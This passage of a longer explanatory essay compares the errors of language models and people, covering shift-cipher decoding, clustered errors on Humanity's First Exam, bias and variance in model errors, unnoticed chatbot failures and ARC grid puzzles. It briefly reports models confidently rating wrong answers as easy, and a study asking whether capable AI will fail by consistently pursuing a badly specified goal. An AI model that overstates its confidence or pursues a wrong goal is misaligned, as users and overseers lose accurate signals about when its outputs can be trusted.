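Other errors should reveal more. Suppose that a person looks up each letter correctly 99 percent of the time, and that the errors are independent. The sentence that GPT-4 turned into a warning about the apocalypse has 42 letters, so the person would decode it perfectly with probability 0.99⁴², or about 66 percent. The figure would be the same for any other shift, and for the same words in a random order. A typical error would be one wrong letter, as in "plannfd". Someone who used the wrong shift would get nonsense throughout. These predictions assume that people follow the procedure.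 Real people might instead save time by guessing the rest of a word from its first few letters, and then the probability of the answer would affect their accuracy too.

A person who ended up with nonsense would at least know something had gone wrong. The researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of fifteen questions it had answered incorrectly, on a scale from 1 to 10, and it gave every one a 1. The sample is small, but the result supports Schneier and Sanders' claim that models make errors without showing signs of doubt.

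### Whether reasoning removes the effect

A reasoning model can write out the letters one at a time, much as the person with the pencil does. McCoy and colleagues had already asked GPT-4 to work step by step. It decoded more messages correctly, but it still did best with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and better on probable sentences.

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was a stronger test because OpenAI had trained it specifically to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the experiments with o1. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between the least and most probable answers was about as large as GPT-4's.

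The effect of rare tasks, however, had almost disappeared. GPT-4 had formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 3 percent accuracy, and o1 reached 99.9 percent. A model that gets nearly everything right on both versions of a task can't show much difference between them, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but did worse on the rarer shift of 12 when the answer was less probable.

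OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens it took. The model used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although it was almost equally accurate on both. It also tended to use more tokens when the right answer was improbable. Psychologists similarly use response times to find differences in difficulty between questions that people always get right.

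McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the preference for probable text could persist after a model is trained to reason. The model still writes each step by predicting text, so probability can affect the steps. And if it considers several lines of reasoning, it may favour the one that leads to the most plausible answer.

Later studies give some, though less direct, evidence of what has happened since, because none of them varied the probability of the answer in a reasoning model. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o's best score with a shift of 12 was 36 percent on natural text and 20 percent on random text. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, but these scores are well above GPT-4's on rare shifts, and it still did better on natural text.

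Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to measure the prior on its own. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any answer, so an unbiased model would have given every shift equal probability. All three favoured some shifts over others. Gemma 3 4B put most of its probability around a single low shift, which the researchers think may reflect Caesar's use of 3. It could also reflect a preference for certain numbers that has nothing to do with ciphers.

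OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a larger and more recent model, showed a similar preference on a much harder problem. In *Rashid* (2026), it had to decipher texts in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French and then translate them into English. It consistently guessed that the hidden language was English, which would have left nothing to translate. Its decipherments had almost no relation to the original texts. English was a reasonable guess for a system that could get nothing from the evidence, since it is the most common language online.

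Reasoning can also introduce errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that longer reasoning helps only up to a certain number of steps, and then makes the results worse, on tasks in which one wrong step ruins the answer, such as following the state of a program through a long series of changes. Larni and colleagues found mixed effects even on short tasks. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, had to recognise palindromes, which are words that read the same in both directions. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 91.9 to 95.5 percent when it was given no examples, but lowered it from 95.2 to 88.6 percent when it was given four, mainly because the model rejected more of the real palindromes.

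### What it means when an error disappears

If a newer model no longer makes an error, the error was not inevitable. This doesn't refute McCoy and colleagues, who claimed only that improbable answers are harder for language models, not impossible. The experiments with o1 show that the underlying bias can remain after the errors have gone. On the acronyms, someone who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly concluded that rare and common tasks had become equally easy.

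A model could have stopped making errors on shift ciphers in at least three ways. It might have seen many more examples of the rare shifts in training, in which case it should still fail on an unfamiliar cipher of the same difficulty. It might write out each letter, in which case improbable answers should still take longer and cause more errors in long messages. Or it might write a short program and run it, as McCoy and colleagues suggest, in which case neither the shift nor the sentence should matter once the program is correct. All three models would get a perfect score on an easy test, so telling them apart requires harder ciphers, longer messages or a record of how much work each answer took.

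## Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

One picture shows a group of coffee mugs, and the question is how many at the front have no steam rising. The answer is four. Most people would find this easy, but models from several companies have got it wrong.

The question comes from Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 simple questions that Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026. Of these, 316 include an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on the questions. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. But on average, they answered every question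 in a family correctly every time for only 85.8 percent of families.

### Right once and right every time

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and that its attempts are independent. Over four attempts,

probability of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

probability of four right answers = p⁴

If a model has a 97 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct is 99.9999 percent, and the chance that all four are correct is 88.5 percent. The first figure is useful if someone can check the answers and pick out a good one. The second matters more when nobody checks, for example when a model sorts a company's incoming mail.

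These figures assume that a model is equally likely to get each question wrong. The last row of the table shows this case for a test of 100 questions. The other two rows show models that also get 97 percent of answers right, but whose errors fall on only a few questions.

| Where the errors fall | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 questions always go wrong | 97% | 97% | 97% |
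| 6 questions go wrong half the time | 97% | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| All 100 go wrong 3% of the time | 97% | 99.9999% | 88.5% |

The single-try score is the same in every row, so only repeated attempts can tell the three models apart.

### Whether the errors fall on the same questions

According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the exam's main measure gives a model credit for a family of four questions only if it answers all four correctly on all four attempts, a total of 16 right answers. If errors fell at random, a model with a single-try rate of 97 percent would get credit for 0.97¹⁶, or 61 percent, of families. The top five models averaged 85.8 percent, so their errors must be concentrated in fewer families than chance would produce.

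OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering 97.8 percent of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, 70 percent of families would have no errors, but 92.4 percent had none. Its wrong answers, an average of 0.35 per family of 16, all fell in the remaining 7.6 percent of families. Those families therefore averaged 0.35/0.076, or between four and five, wrong answers each, compared with the 1.2 expected in families with errors if errors were independent.

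Four or five errors out of 16 could mean that Astra nearly always fails one of the four questions, or that it sometimes fails each of them. It doesn't fail any family every time, since each of the top five models solved every family at least once.

This counts against Schneier and Sanders' claim that models' errors don't cluster, at least for closely related questions. The errors also cluster by type. Kelly and colleagues classed 73 percent of wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23 percent. Visual errors are common partly because 58 percent of the exam's questions include an image. If those questions account for 73 percent of the errors, models are about twice as likely to answer a question incorrectly when it includes an image.

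Extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols, probably because the model reasons in text. If it has misread the picture, further steps will often build on the misreading. A person who was unsure of a detail, such as how many mugs are steaming, would look at the picture again.

### How people do on easy questions

Human raters also made mistakes. Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8 percent on the original questions in a single attempt. Their error rate was about three times that of the best models, though this comparison is rough because the models' scores also cover the variations. At least three of the four raters answered each original question correctly, so the average means that about 37 percent of the questions received one wrong answer.

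The raters' average also doesn't show how reliable any one person is. If a person's errors were independent, someone with a 90.8 percent success rate would get 16 answers in a row right only 21 percent of the time, close to the weakest of the 18 models, which did so for 18.6 percent of families. But the real human figure could be much higher, because people tend to repeat their errors, as they did in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*.

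Other human errors on easy tasks are momentary lapses. Psychologists provoke them with the sustained attention to response task, in which people watch a stream of digits and press a key for every one except 3. Pressing soon becomes automatic, and people often press for a 3. They know the rule and usually notice the error at once, so this is a slip in Norman's sense. The error rate depends heavily on the pace and tedium of the task, so there is no single human lapse rate to compare with a model's 3 percent. A model doesn't get bored in this way, and each attempt in the exam was separate from the others, so its varying errors need another explanation, such as the random draw of tokens.

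### The jagged frontier

Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add two fractions, so when a person succeeds at a hard task, we can guess that they will succeed at easier ones too. That guess is less reliable for models, which can do some tasks that people find extremely hard but fail at others that people find trivial. Researchers call this uneven boundary between what models can and can't do the "jagged frontier", a phrase that Kelly and colleagues trace to a 2023 field experiment on office work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues.

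How hard a question is for people is still some guide to whether a model will get it right. In a 2024 study in Nature, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several generations of models on questions that ranged from very easy to very hard for people. The models did worse as the questions got harder, but they also made errors on the easiest ones, so users couldn't safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. The later models also declined fewer questions than the earlier ones and gave more wrong answers instead.

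The models in that study are now several generations old. Humanity's First Exam indicates that the gap on easy questions is now small for the best models but hasn't closed. It contains no hard questions, so it can't show how well a question's difficulty for humans predicts model errors overall.

The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found a more extreme result on standardised maths questions, where the success of the AI they tested did not correlate with how difficult people found the questions. The two results are compatible because correlations tend to be weaker when the questions cover a narrower range, and a school maths test varies much less than a set of questions running from adding small numbers to graduate science.

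### Systematic and varying errors

When a model gets an easy question wrong, it makes a practical difference whether it would do so again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting models' errors into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the part that changes between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

The split is easiest to follow for programming tasks, where the code that a model writes either passes a test or fails it. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose that the model fails the test in a share e of its attempts. Its average score is then 1 − e, which falls short of a perfect score by e. The bias is this shortfall, so

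bias² = e²

variance = e(1 − e)

and the two add up to e, the failure rate. A model that always fails has only bias. One that fails a tenth of the time has an error of 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance.

Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when every error is the same each time, to 1, when the errors follow no pattern. The three models in the table above score 0, 0.5 and 0.97. All three make the same number of errors, so incoherence is separate from accuracy, and a better model can be more incoherent than a worse one.

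The study used at least 30 samples per question from models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, programming and questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice questions, the study used a version of the split based on the probabilities of the answers.

The clearest finding was that errors varied more when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone might have explained this, since harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning had more variable errors than shorter ones, although average accuracy was about the same.

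Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. The trend on easy questions fits the pattern in Humanity's First Exam, where the best models' remaining errors fall into a few families.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) gives a more recent example from root cause analysis, the work of finding out why a system failed. It compares three runs each of a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol. Luna was inconsistent on 32 to 36 percent of the cases, depending on the set-up, solving them in some runs but not in others. Sol was inconsistent on 7 or 8 percent, but the share of cases it solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher than Luna's. Sol was mainly more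 reliable at cases that Luna could already solve some of the time.

Letting Luna work in several rounds, instead of answering in one go, reduced its systematic failures. The share of cases it failed in all three runs fell from 26 percent to between 14 and 16 percent, but the share it solved in only some runs stayed about the same. Systematic and occasional failures can therefore have different remedies.

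Repeating a question reduces variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over groups of up to 32 attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias did not change. Taking the majority of three answers would cut a 10 percent error rate on a question to 2.8 percent if the attempts were independent, but it would not help with a question that the model always gets wrong. Schneier and Sanders' suggestion of asking a model the same thing many times therefore works best for the errors in the last row of the table and not at all for those in the first.

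Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They expect erratic failures to be common on long, complex tasks. But their evidence comes from tasks with a clear right answer, and they acknowledge that consistent errors could dominate when developers train a system towards a badly specified goal.

### What people conclude from one error

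A person's error on an easy question is strong evidence about their ability. An adult who can't say what colour grass is, for example, will probably do badly in a chemistry exam, because people who know chemistry hardly ever make such an error. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people apply the same reasoning to AI. Participants expected it to do better on maths questions that people find easy, and they took a failure on an easy question as a sign that it would fail on harder ones. These expectations were wrong because the AI's results were unrelated to how difficult people found the questions.

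Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied such judgements over a much wider range of subjects. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature and arithmetic.

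For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. To predict when they would, the researchers trained a small language model on the judgements. The average predicted probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. In one example, the model predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would be more likely than a right one to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question. Since these are a model's predictions for random pairs, they show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

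People can also trust a model too much after a right answer. Participants who saw Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got an arithmetic question wrong. The model also correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football team, but got an almost identical question wrong.

A more capable model can be less useful if people trust it with tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who understands the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and its answers will always be right. If the user assumes the second model can do all three and gives it equal amounts of each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

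The researchers then compared people's predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4 came first when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for someone who would use a model only if at least 99 percent sure it would answer correctly. The scores in the second case were close, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and the best model at 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. People's expectations may have changed since 2024 as they have become more used to these systems.

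The scores in Humanity's First Exam suggest that a silly error today is fair evidence that a model is one of the weaker ones. The weakest model made at least one error in 81.4 percent of question families and Astra in 7.6 percent, so an error somewhere in a family is about 11 times as probable from the weakest model. One success is almost no evidence of which of the two produced it, because the weakest model solved about 99 percent of families at least once and Astra solved all of them.

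A model's error on an easy question is much weaker evidence about its ability in other subjects than about its ability to answer that kind of question. Claude Fable 5.2 made at least one error in about a quarter of the question families, yet it is a later version of the model that helped refute the Jacobian conjecture. Anyone who judged its mathematics by a miscounted row of mugs, as they might judge a person's, would have badly underestimated it, though they would have been right not to rely on it for counting mugs.

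### Which errors people hear about

The exam's questions are not a fair sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues started with widely shared posts on X and Reddit about elementary errors by new models, then wrote new questions that tested the same kinds of skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required "shock value", meaning a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

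This selection strongly favors questions that models get wrong more often. Five models with four attempts each make 20 attempts. A question that models get wrong one time in ten has an 88 percent chance of producing at least one error and passing this part of the selection. For a question they get wrong one time in a thousand, the chance is 2 percent, so the first question is 44 times as likely to pass. The models' error rate on ordinary easy questions is therefore probably well below the exam's 2 to 4 percent.

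The selection also exaggerates the contrast with people, because it includes only questions that are easy for people and hard for at least one model, and leaves out those that models find easy and people get wrong. But the selection doesn't undermine the evidence that errors cluster, which comes from comparing a model's single answers with its repeated answers to the same questions.

Errors that spread on social media go through a similar selection, but first somebody has to notice them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label each one, using a list of signals that it and two other models had found in the text. It classed 63 percent as involving some kind of failure. In 79 percent of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

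Some of the users who didn't complain accepted a confident wrong answer. Others got a plausible answer to a question they hadn't quite asked, and many left. Silence is weak evidence that a user didn't notice a failure, because in 63 percent of all the conversations the user wrote only one message, before seeing any answer, and so had no opportunity to complain. Among conversations with more than one message from the user, the share of invisible failures was 50 percent. The labels also depend on AI systems' judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94 percent of cases when both worked from the list of signals, but on only 86 percent when they worked from the conversations.

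Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. The fall is informative, but the share of invisible failures isn't, because these exchanges ended with the model's answer and no user saw it.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and are often experts. An absurd miscount is just as easy to spot, and it is also funny and fits in a screenshot. A wrong date in a fluent summary of a treaty is harder to notice and gives people little reason to share it. Absurd errors will therefore be overrepresented among the errors people share, even if plausible ones are far more common and do more harm.

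We can learn very little from a steady supply of screenshots about how often models make absurd errors, because the number of conversations is so large. Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate that ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If only one message in a million led to an absurd error, there would still be 2,600 such errors every day.

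## Puzzles made of coloured grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to compare how well people and machines learn a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of grids made of coloured cells. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell. There are 800 public puzzles, half in a training set and half in a harder evaluation set.

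In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave these puzzles to 1,729 people online. Most people received five puzzles, with up to three attempts at each, and learned after each attempt only whether it was right. On the first attempt, they solved 59.9 percent of the training puzzles and 47.8 percent of the evaluation puzzles. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one person. The best language models now get nearly all of these puzzles right, so the errors of weaker models are more informative.

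### Why free-form answers are informative

Unlike a multiple-choice test, ARC has no preset wrong answers, so errors can reveal misunderstandings that the designer didn't think of. There are a billion ways to fill even a three-by-three grid with ten colours, so two people who answered at random would almost never agree. If several people independently give the same wrong grid, they have probably followed the same wrong rule. It should then be possible to work out the rule from the answer, as with the children's subtraction errors.

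Doing this by hand would take too long, because the people in H-ARC produced thousands of different wrong grids. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) automated the work in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, and also applied their method to two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS solved 25, 51 and 72 percent of the training puzzles at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much it writes before it answers. Qwen solved 81 percent.

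### From a wrong grid to a wrong rule

The researchers first removed answers that probably didn't come from a wrong rule. These were blank grids, copies of a grid already on the screen, and larger grids with only one or two wrong cells, which could be misclicks. In Reason's terms, they were trying to remove the slips and keep the mistakes. This left 7,402 wrong answers from people. The method then has five steps:

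1. Take a program that carries out the correct rule. The programs use a small language made for ARC, with 160 operations such as rotating a grid or finding the least common object. People had already written programs for the training puzzles, and a language model wrote those for the evaluation puzzles.
2. Show a language model, Google's Gemini, the puzzle, the correct program and the wrong grid. Ask it to change at most two, four or eight lines so that the program would produce the wrong grid. It gets five tries at each limit.
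3. Delete any lines that no longer affect the result.
4. Run each edited program on the new grid, and keep it only if it reproduces the wrong answer. Larger grids may differ in up to two cells.
5. Run the remaining programs on the example grids to see which examples the wrong rule would have explained.

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red. An edited program that picks the rightmost shape reproduces this answer. It also gives the right result for the first two examples, where the least common shape is also the rightmost, but fails on the third. Someone who looked only at the first two examples would have no reason to prefer either rule. The two rules give different answers on the new grid, just as the ways of subtracting did on 53 − 27.

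### What the errors have in common

The method reproduced 49.1 percent of people's wrong answers and between 51.5 percent (Qwen) and 62.8 percent (GPT-OSS at low effort) of the models' wrong answers. For the human errors it reproduced, changing about three lines of the correct program was typically enough.

A language model then compared each edited program with the correct one and assigned it to one of seven categories, or to none. The table shows each category's share of people's errors on the training puzzles, counting only the errors that the method could reproduce.

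| Category | Example | Share of human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong feature | Colour the rightmost shape red instead of the least common one | 45.2% |
| Missing steps | Repeat a picture four times but leave out the rotations | 11.9% |
| Wrong transformation | Recolour a shape that should be mirrored | 10.8% |
| Wrong choice within the right type of operation | Rotate anticlockwise instead of clockwise | Under 5% |
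| Too narrow a scope | Change only some of the shapes | Under 5% |
| Wrong order | Do B and then A instead of A and then B | Under 5% |
| Off by one | Make a shape one cell too short | Under 5% |
| None of these | A rule with no recognisable relation to the correct one | 22.3% |

Choosing the wrong feature was the most common error for the models too. It accounted for 63.7 percent of Qwen's errors and 61.6 percent of GPT-OSS's errors at high effort, compared with 42.6 percent at low effort for GPT-OSS. These figures come from 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models got wrong at least once, so they aren't directly comparable with the human figure in the table.

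Both people and models also simplified the rules. In one puzzle, the solver had to try eight rotations and reflections of a small picture and choose the one that matched some coloured cells around it. Some people always flipped the picture the same way, a simpler rule that doesn't need 14 of the lines in the correct program.

Of the human errors that the method reproduced, 20.9 percent came from rules that fitted some of the examples but not all. Another 1.7 percent came from rules that fitted every example and differed from the intended rule only on the new grid. The people who made these errors arguably found a valid rule but got no credit for it. On the 56 shared puzzles, 40 percent of Qwen's errors came from rules that fitted some of the examples, compared with 20.2 percent for GPT-OSS at low effort.

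### Where people and models differ

Different puzzles were hard for people and for models. LeGris and colleagues ranked the puzzles by how often each group solved them, then compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation between people and each model version was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model versions.

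Some of this difference may come from the set-up. Three of the four versions are the same model with different amounts of reasoning, so they should resemble each other. The models also received the grids as rows of digits, one digit per colour, while people saw coloured pictures. A shape that stands out in a picture may be hard to find in rows of digits, so this is not a species-fair comparison in Firestone's sense.

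The researchers also trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into groups, to tell human errors from model errors. The classifiers' only input for each error was which operations the edited program had gained or lost compared with the correct one. A classifier's score is the probability that it rates the model's error as more machine-like when given one human error and one model error picked at random from the same puzzle. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1.

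| Errors compared with people's | Accuracy of the model | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25% | 0.74 to 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51% | 0.68 to 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72% | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 0.58 to 0.61 |

People solved 59.9 percent of the puzzles. The classifiers could recognise the errors of models less accurate than people, but for the two more accurate models, their scores were not reliably better than guessing. The weaker models also made more errors, which gave the classifiers more to learn from. They had 991 errors from GPT-OSS at low effort to train on and only 197 from Qwen. The results therefore do not establish that models' errors become more humanlike as the models improve.

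One version of Gemini proposed the programs for the human errors and another proposed those for the model errors, so a classifier might have partly learned to tell the two versions apart. This can't have helped much, because it would have applied equally to Qwen, whose errors the classifiers could barely distinguish from people's.

No single operation was enough to identify an error as a model's. Programs for the models' errors added a step of arithmetic, such as doubling a number, in 10 to 16 percent of cases, which is only two or three times the rate of about 5 percent for people. People skipped a single step of drawing or colouring more often than the models did.

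In 2024, *H-ARC* compared people with systems built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that human and machine errors on these puzzles were different in nature. Wrong grids from both people and machines differed from the correct answer in about 19 percent of their cells, but the human grids differed from the machine grids in 25 percent. This is weak evidence without a figure for how much two people's wrong grids differ, since those might differ just as much.

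### Whether both settle for a good-enough rule

LeGris and colleagues think their results are consistent with satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. On this account, a person or model finds a simple rule that fits some of the examples and stops there. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the list of shared features suggests.

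The method left about half of the errors unexplained. Explaining some of those may have required more edits, and others may not have come from any coherent rule. Some people may have used a rule more complicated than the correct one, which the method would tend to miss because it can replace lines but not add them. The errors it did explain are therefore the most likely to look like simplified versions of the correct rule.

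Reproducing an answer also doesn't prove that a person or model followed a rule. The method reproduced the largest share of errors for GPT-OSS at low effort, but about a third of those errors fell into none of the seven categories. If we leave out uncategorised errors, the method found a recognisable departure from the correct rule for about 41 percent of people's wrong answers to the training puzzles.

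An edited program can only stay the same length or get shorter, so shorter programs alone don't show that wrong rules are simpler. To control for this, the researchers ran the same procedure with the correct grid as the target. On the training puzzles, these control programs were 5.2 percent shorter than the originals, while programs for people's errors were 19.1 percent shorter. The researchers used the difference to estimate how much people simplified, which was 13.9 percentage points on the training puzzles and 21.5 points on the evaluation puzzles.

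This control may not remove the whole bias. The original program produces the correct grid, so an edit that keeps the answer right usually leaves most of the program's lines in use. An edit that makes the answer wrong is more likely to leave some lines unused, whether or not the person's rule was simple. A better control would use wrong answers that nobody reached by simplifying, such as those produced by random changes to the program.

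The comparison between reasoning settings avoids this problem because it includes only wrong answers. On the shared puzzles, GPT-OSS's error programs were 29.3 percent shorter than the controls at low effort, 23.3 percent at medium and 18.6 percent at high. The procedure was the same each time, so its bias can't easily explain the trend. This is the best evidence that limited reasoning leads to simpler rules, at least in one model. H-ARC set no time limit for its human participants and didn't vary how long they could think.

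Using a language model to propose the programs could also bias the result. The researchers asked Gemini what "alternative or partial rule" the person may have inferred, which is close to what the study then found. But every program had to reproduce the wrong grid when it ran, so Gemini couldn't invent a fit. The researchers also tried every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million programs, without a language model. This reproduced 25.8 percent of the human errors on the training puzzles, about half as many as the full method, so a good part of the result doesn't depend on Gemini's suggestions.

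Running the program doesn't show which rule the person used, because several programs can produce the same wrong grid. The method found a median of two programs per error. To see how much this matters, the researchers made 148 artificial errors with known causes. With a limit of three changed lines, the method reproduced all but one of the wrong grids, but it found the exact program in only about two-thirds of cases. It put 76.4 percent of the errors in the right category. Real errors are probably harder for the method, since most of the artificial ones involved only one changed line. The large lead of "wrong feature" over the other categories would probably hold at this rate of misclassification, but small differences between categories might not.

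The most direct test of satisficing is to check which examples each rule explained, and the result is mixed. More than three-quarters of the human errors that the method reproduced came from rules that fitted none of the examples exactly. Rules that fitted at least one example account for only about 11 percent of all the wrong answers analysed. Someone who repeated a picture four times without rotating it could have seen from the examples that this was wrong, but may have answered without checking. They may also have known the rule and found the rotations too tedious to draw, in which case the error is weak evidence of the rule they had in mind.

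When a person's rule fitted only some of the examples, it tended to fit the earliest ones. On the training puzzles, 41 percent of these partial rules fitted an unbroken run starting with the first example, and 17 percent fitted a run ending with the last. People may have checked the examples in order and stopped too soon, but LeGris and colleagues point out that puzzle designers may also put the simplest examples first. All three versions of GPT-OSS showed the same pattern across all the training puzzles they got wrong. They may also have stopped too soon, or the pattern may come from the puzzles.

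People's second attempts give some further support. Nearly a third of those who got a training puzzle wrong at first solved it on their second attempt, after learning only that their answer was wrong. Many of them could evidently find the rule but had answered too soon, though some may only have corrected a misclick.

### Right grids from unintended rules

Nobody would have noticed the rightmost-shape rule if the least common shape in the new grid had also been the rightmost one. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases by asking models to state their rule as well as give the answer. It used ConceptARC, a collection of 480 simpler problems built around ideas such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3 got 75.6 percent right when it could run code, and people got 73 percent.

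People did better than the models when judged on the rules they gave. For about 27 percent of the grids o3 got right, its rule was wrong or fitted the examples in a way the designers hadn't intended. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 percent for people. The researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19 percent of people's right grids. If all of those rules were wrong or unintended, the human figure would rise to 26 percent, almost the same as o3's, but this is unlikely.

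Many of the unintended rules used the digits that stood for colours. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, sort them by digit and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of how the researchers had happened to number the colours. People saw pictures without digits, so they couldn't have made this mistake. They might have used similar shortcuts if they had seen rows of digits, but nobody has tested this.

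Beger and colleagues replaced the digits that represent colours in the ARC evaluation puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?". The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77 to 63 percent in one run and from 81 to 67 percent in another. The change should not affect a solver who reasons about colours and shapes, so the model evidently relied on the usual format. It may have used rules about numbers, but the unfamiliar symbols may also have been harder for it to read.

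A model that gives an unintended rule for a problem may not do so every time. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the problems, its rule fell into the same class (intended, unintended or wrong) all three times in only 54 to 56 percent of cases.

More test grids for each puzzle would expose many unintended rules. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one grid right in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent, so one right grid was poor evidence that it would get the rest right. The study did not examine the rules behind the model's grids, so some of the failures may be errors in carrying out the correct rule.

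Giving more examples can also help, because each one eliminates some of the wrong rules. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. It got all ten test grids right in 2 percent of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and in 58 percent when given 24.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) builds on the idea of Potemkin understanding and tested whether models could use the same rule in different ways. A model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an answer. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 63 to 89 percent of the ordinary ARC training puzzles right, but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 percent. Having to pass five tests explains part of the drop. But when a model had written a correct program and then failed another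 test, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21 percent of the time, so most of these failures can't have come from applying a wrong rule consistently.

*PotARCin* also tested the models' judgement on wrong grids that people had produced in H-ARC. GPT-5.4 accepted 8.2 percent of these as correct, compared with 1.9 to 6.5 percent of computer-generated wrong grids, depending on the kind. This fits the idea that people's errors often come from a plausible but wrong rule, which makes them harder to spot than arbitrary changes.

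Models can also find the right rule and still give the wrong grid. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the ConceptARC problems as pictures and let it run code, it got 29 percent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the problems. It often got the size of the grid wrong or put a shape slightly out of place, so its score on the grids understated how often it found the rule.

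## Everyday reasoning and hard sentences

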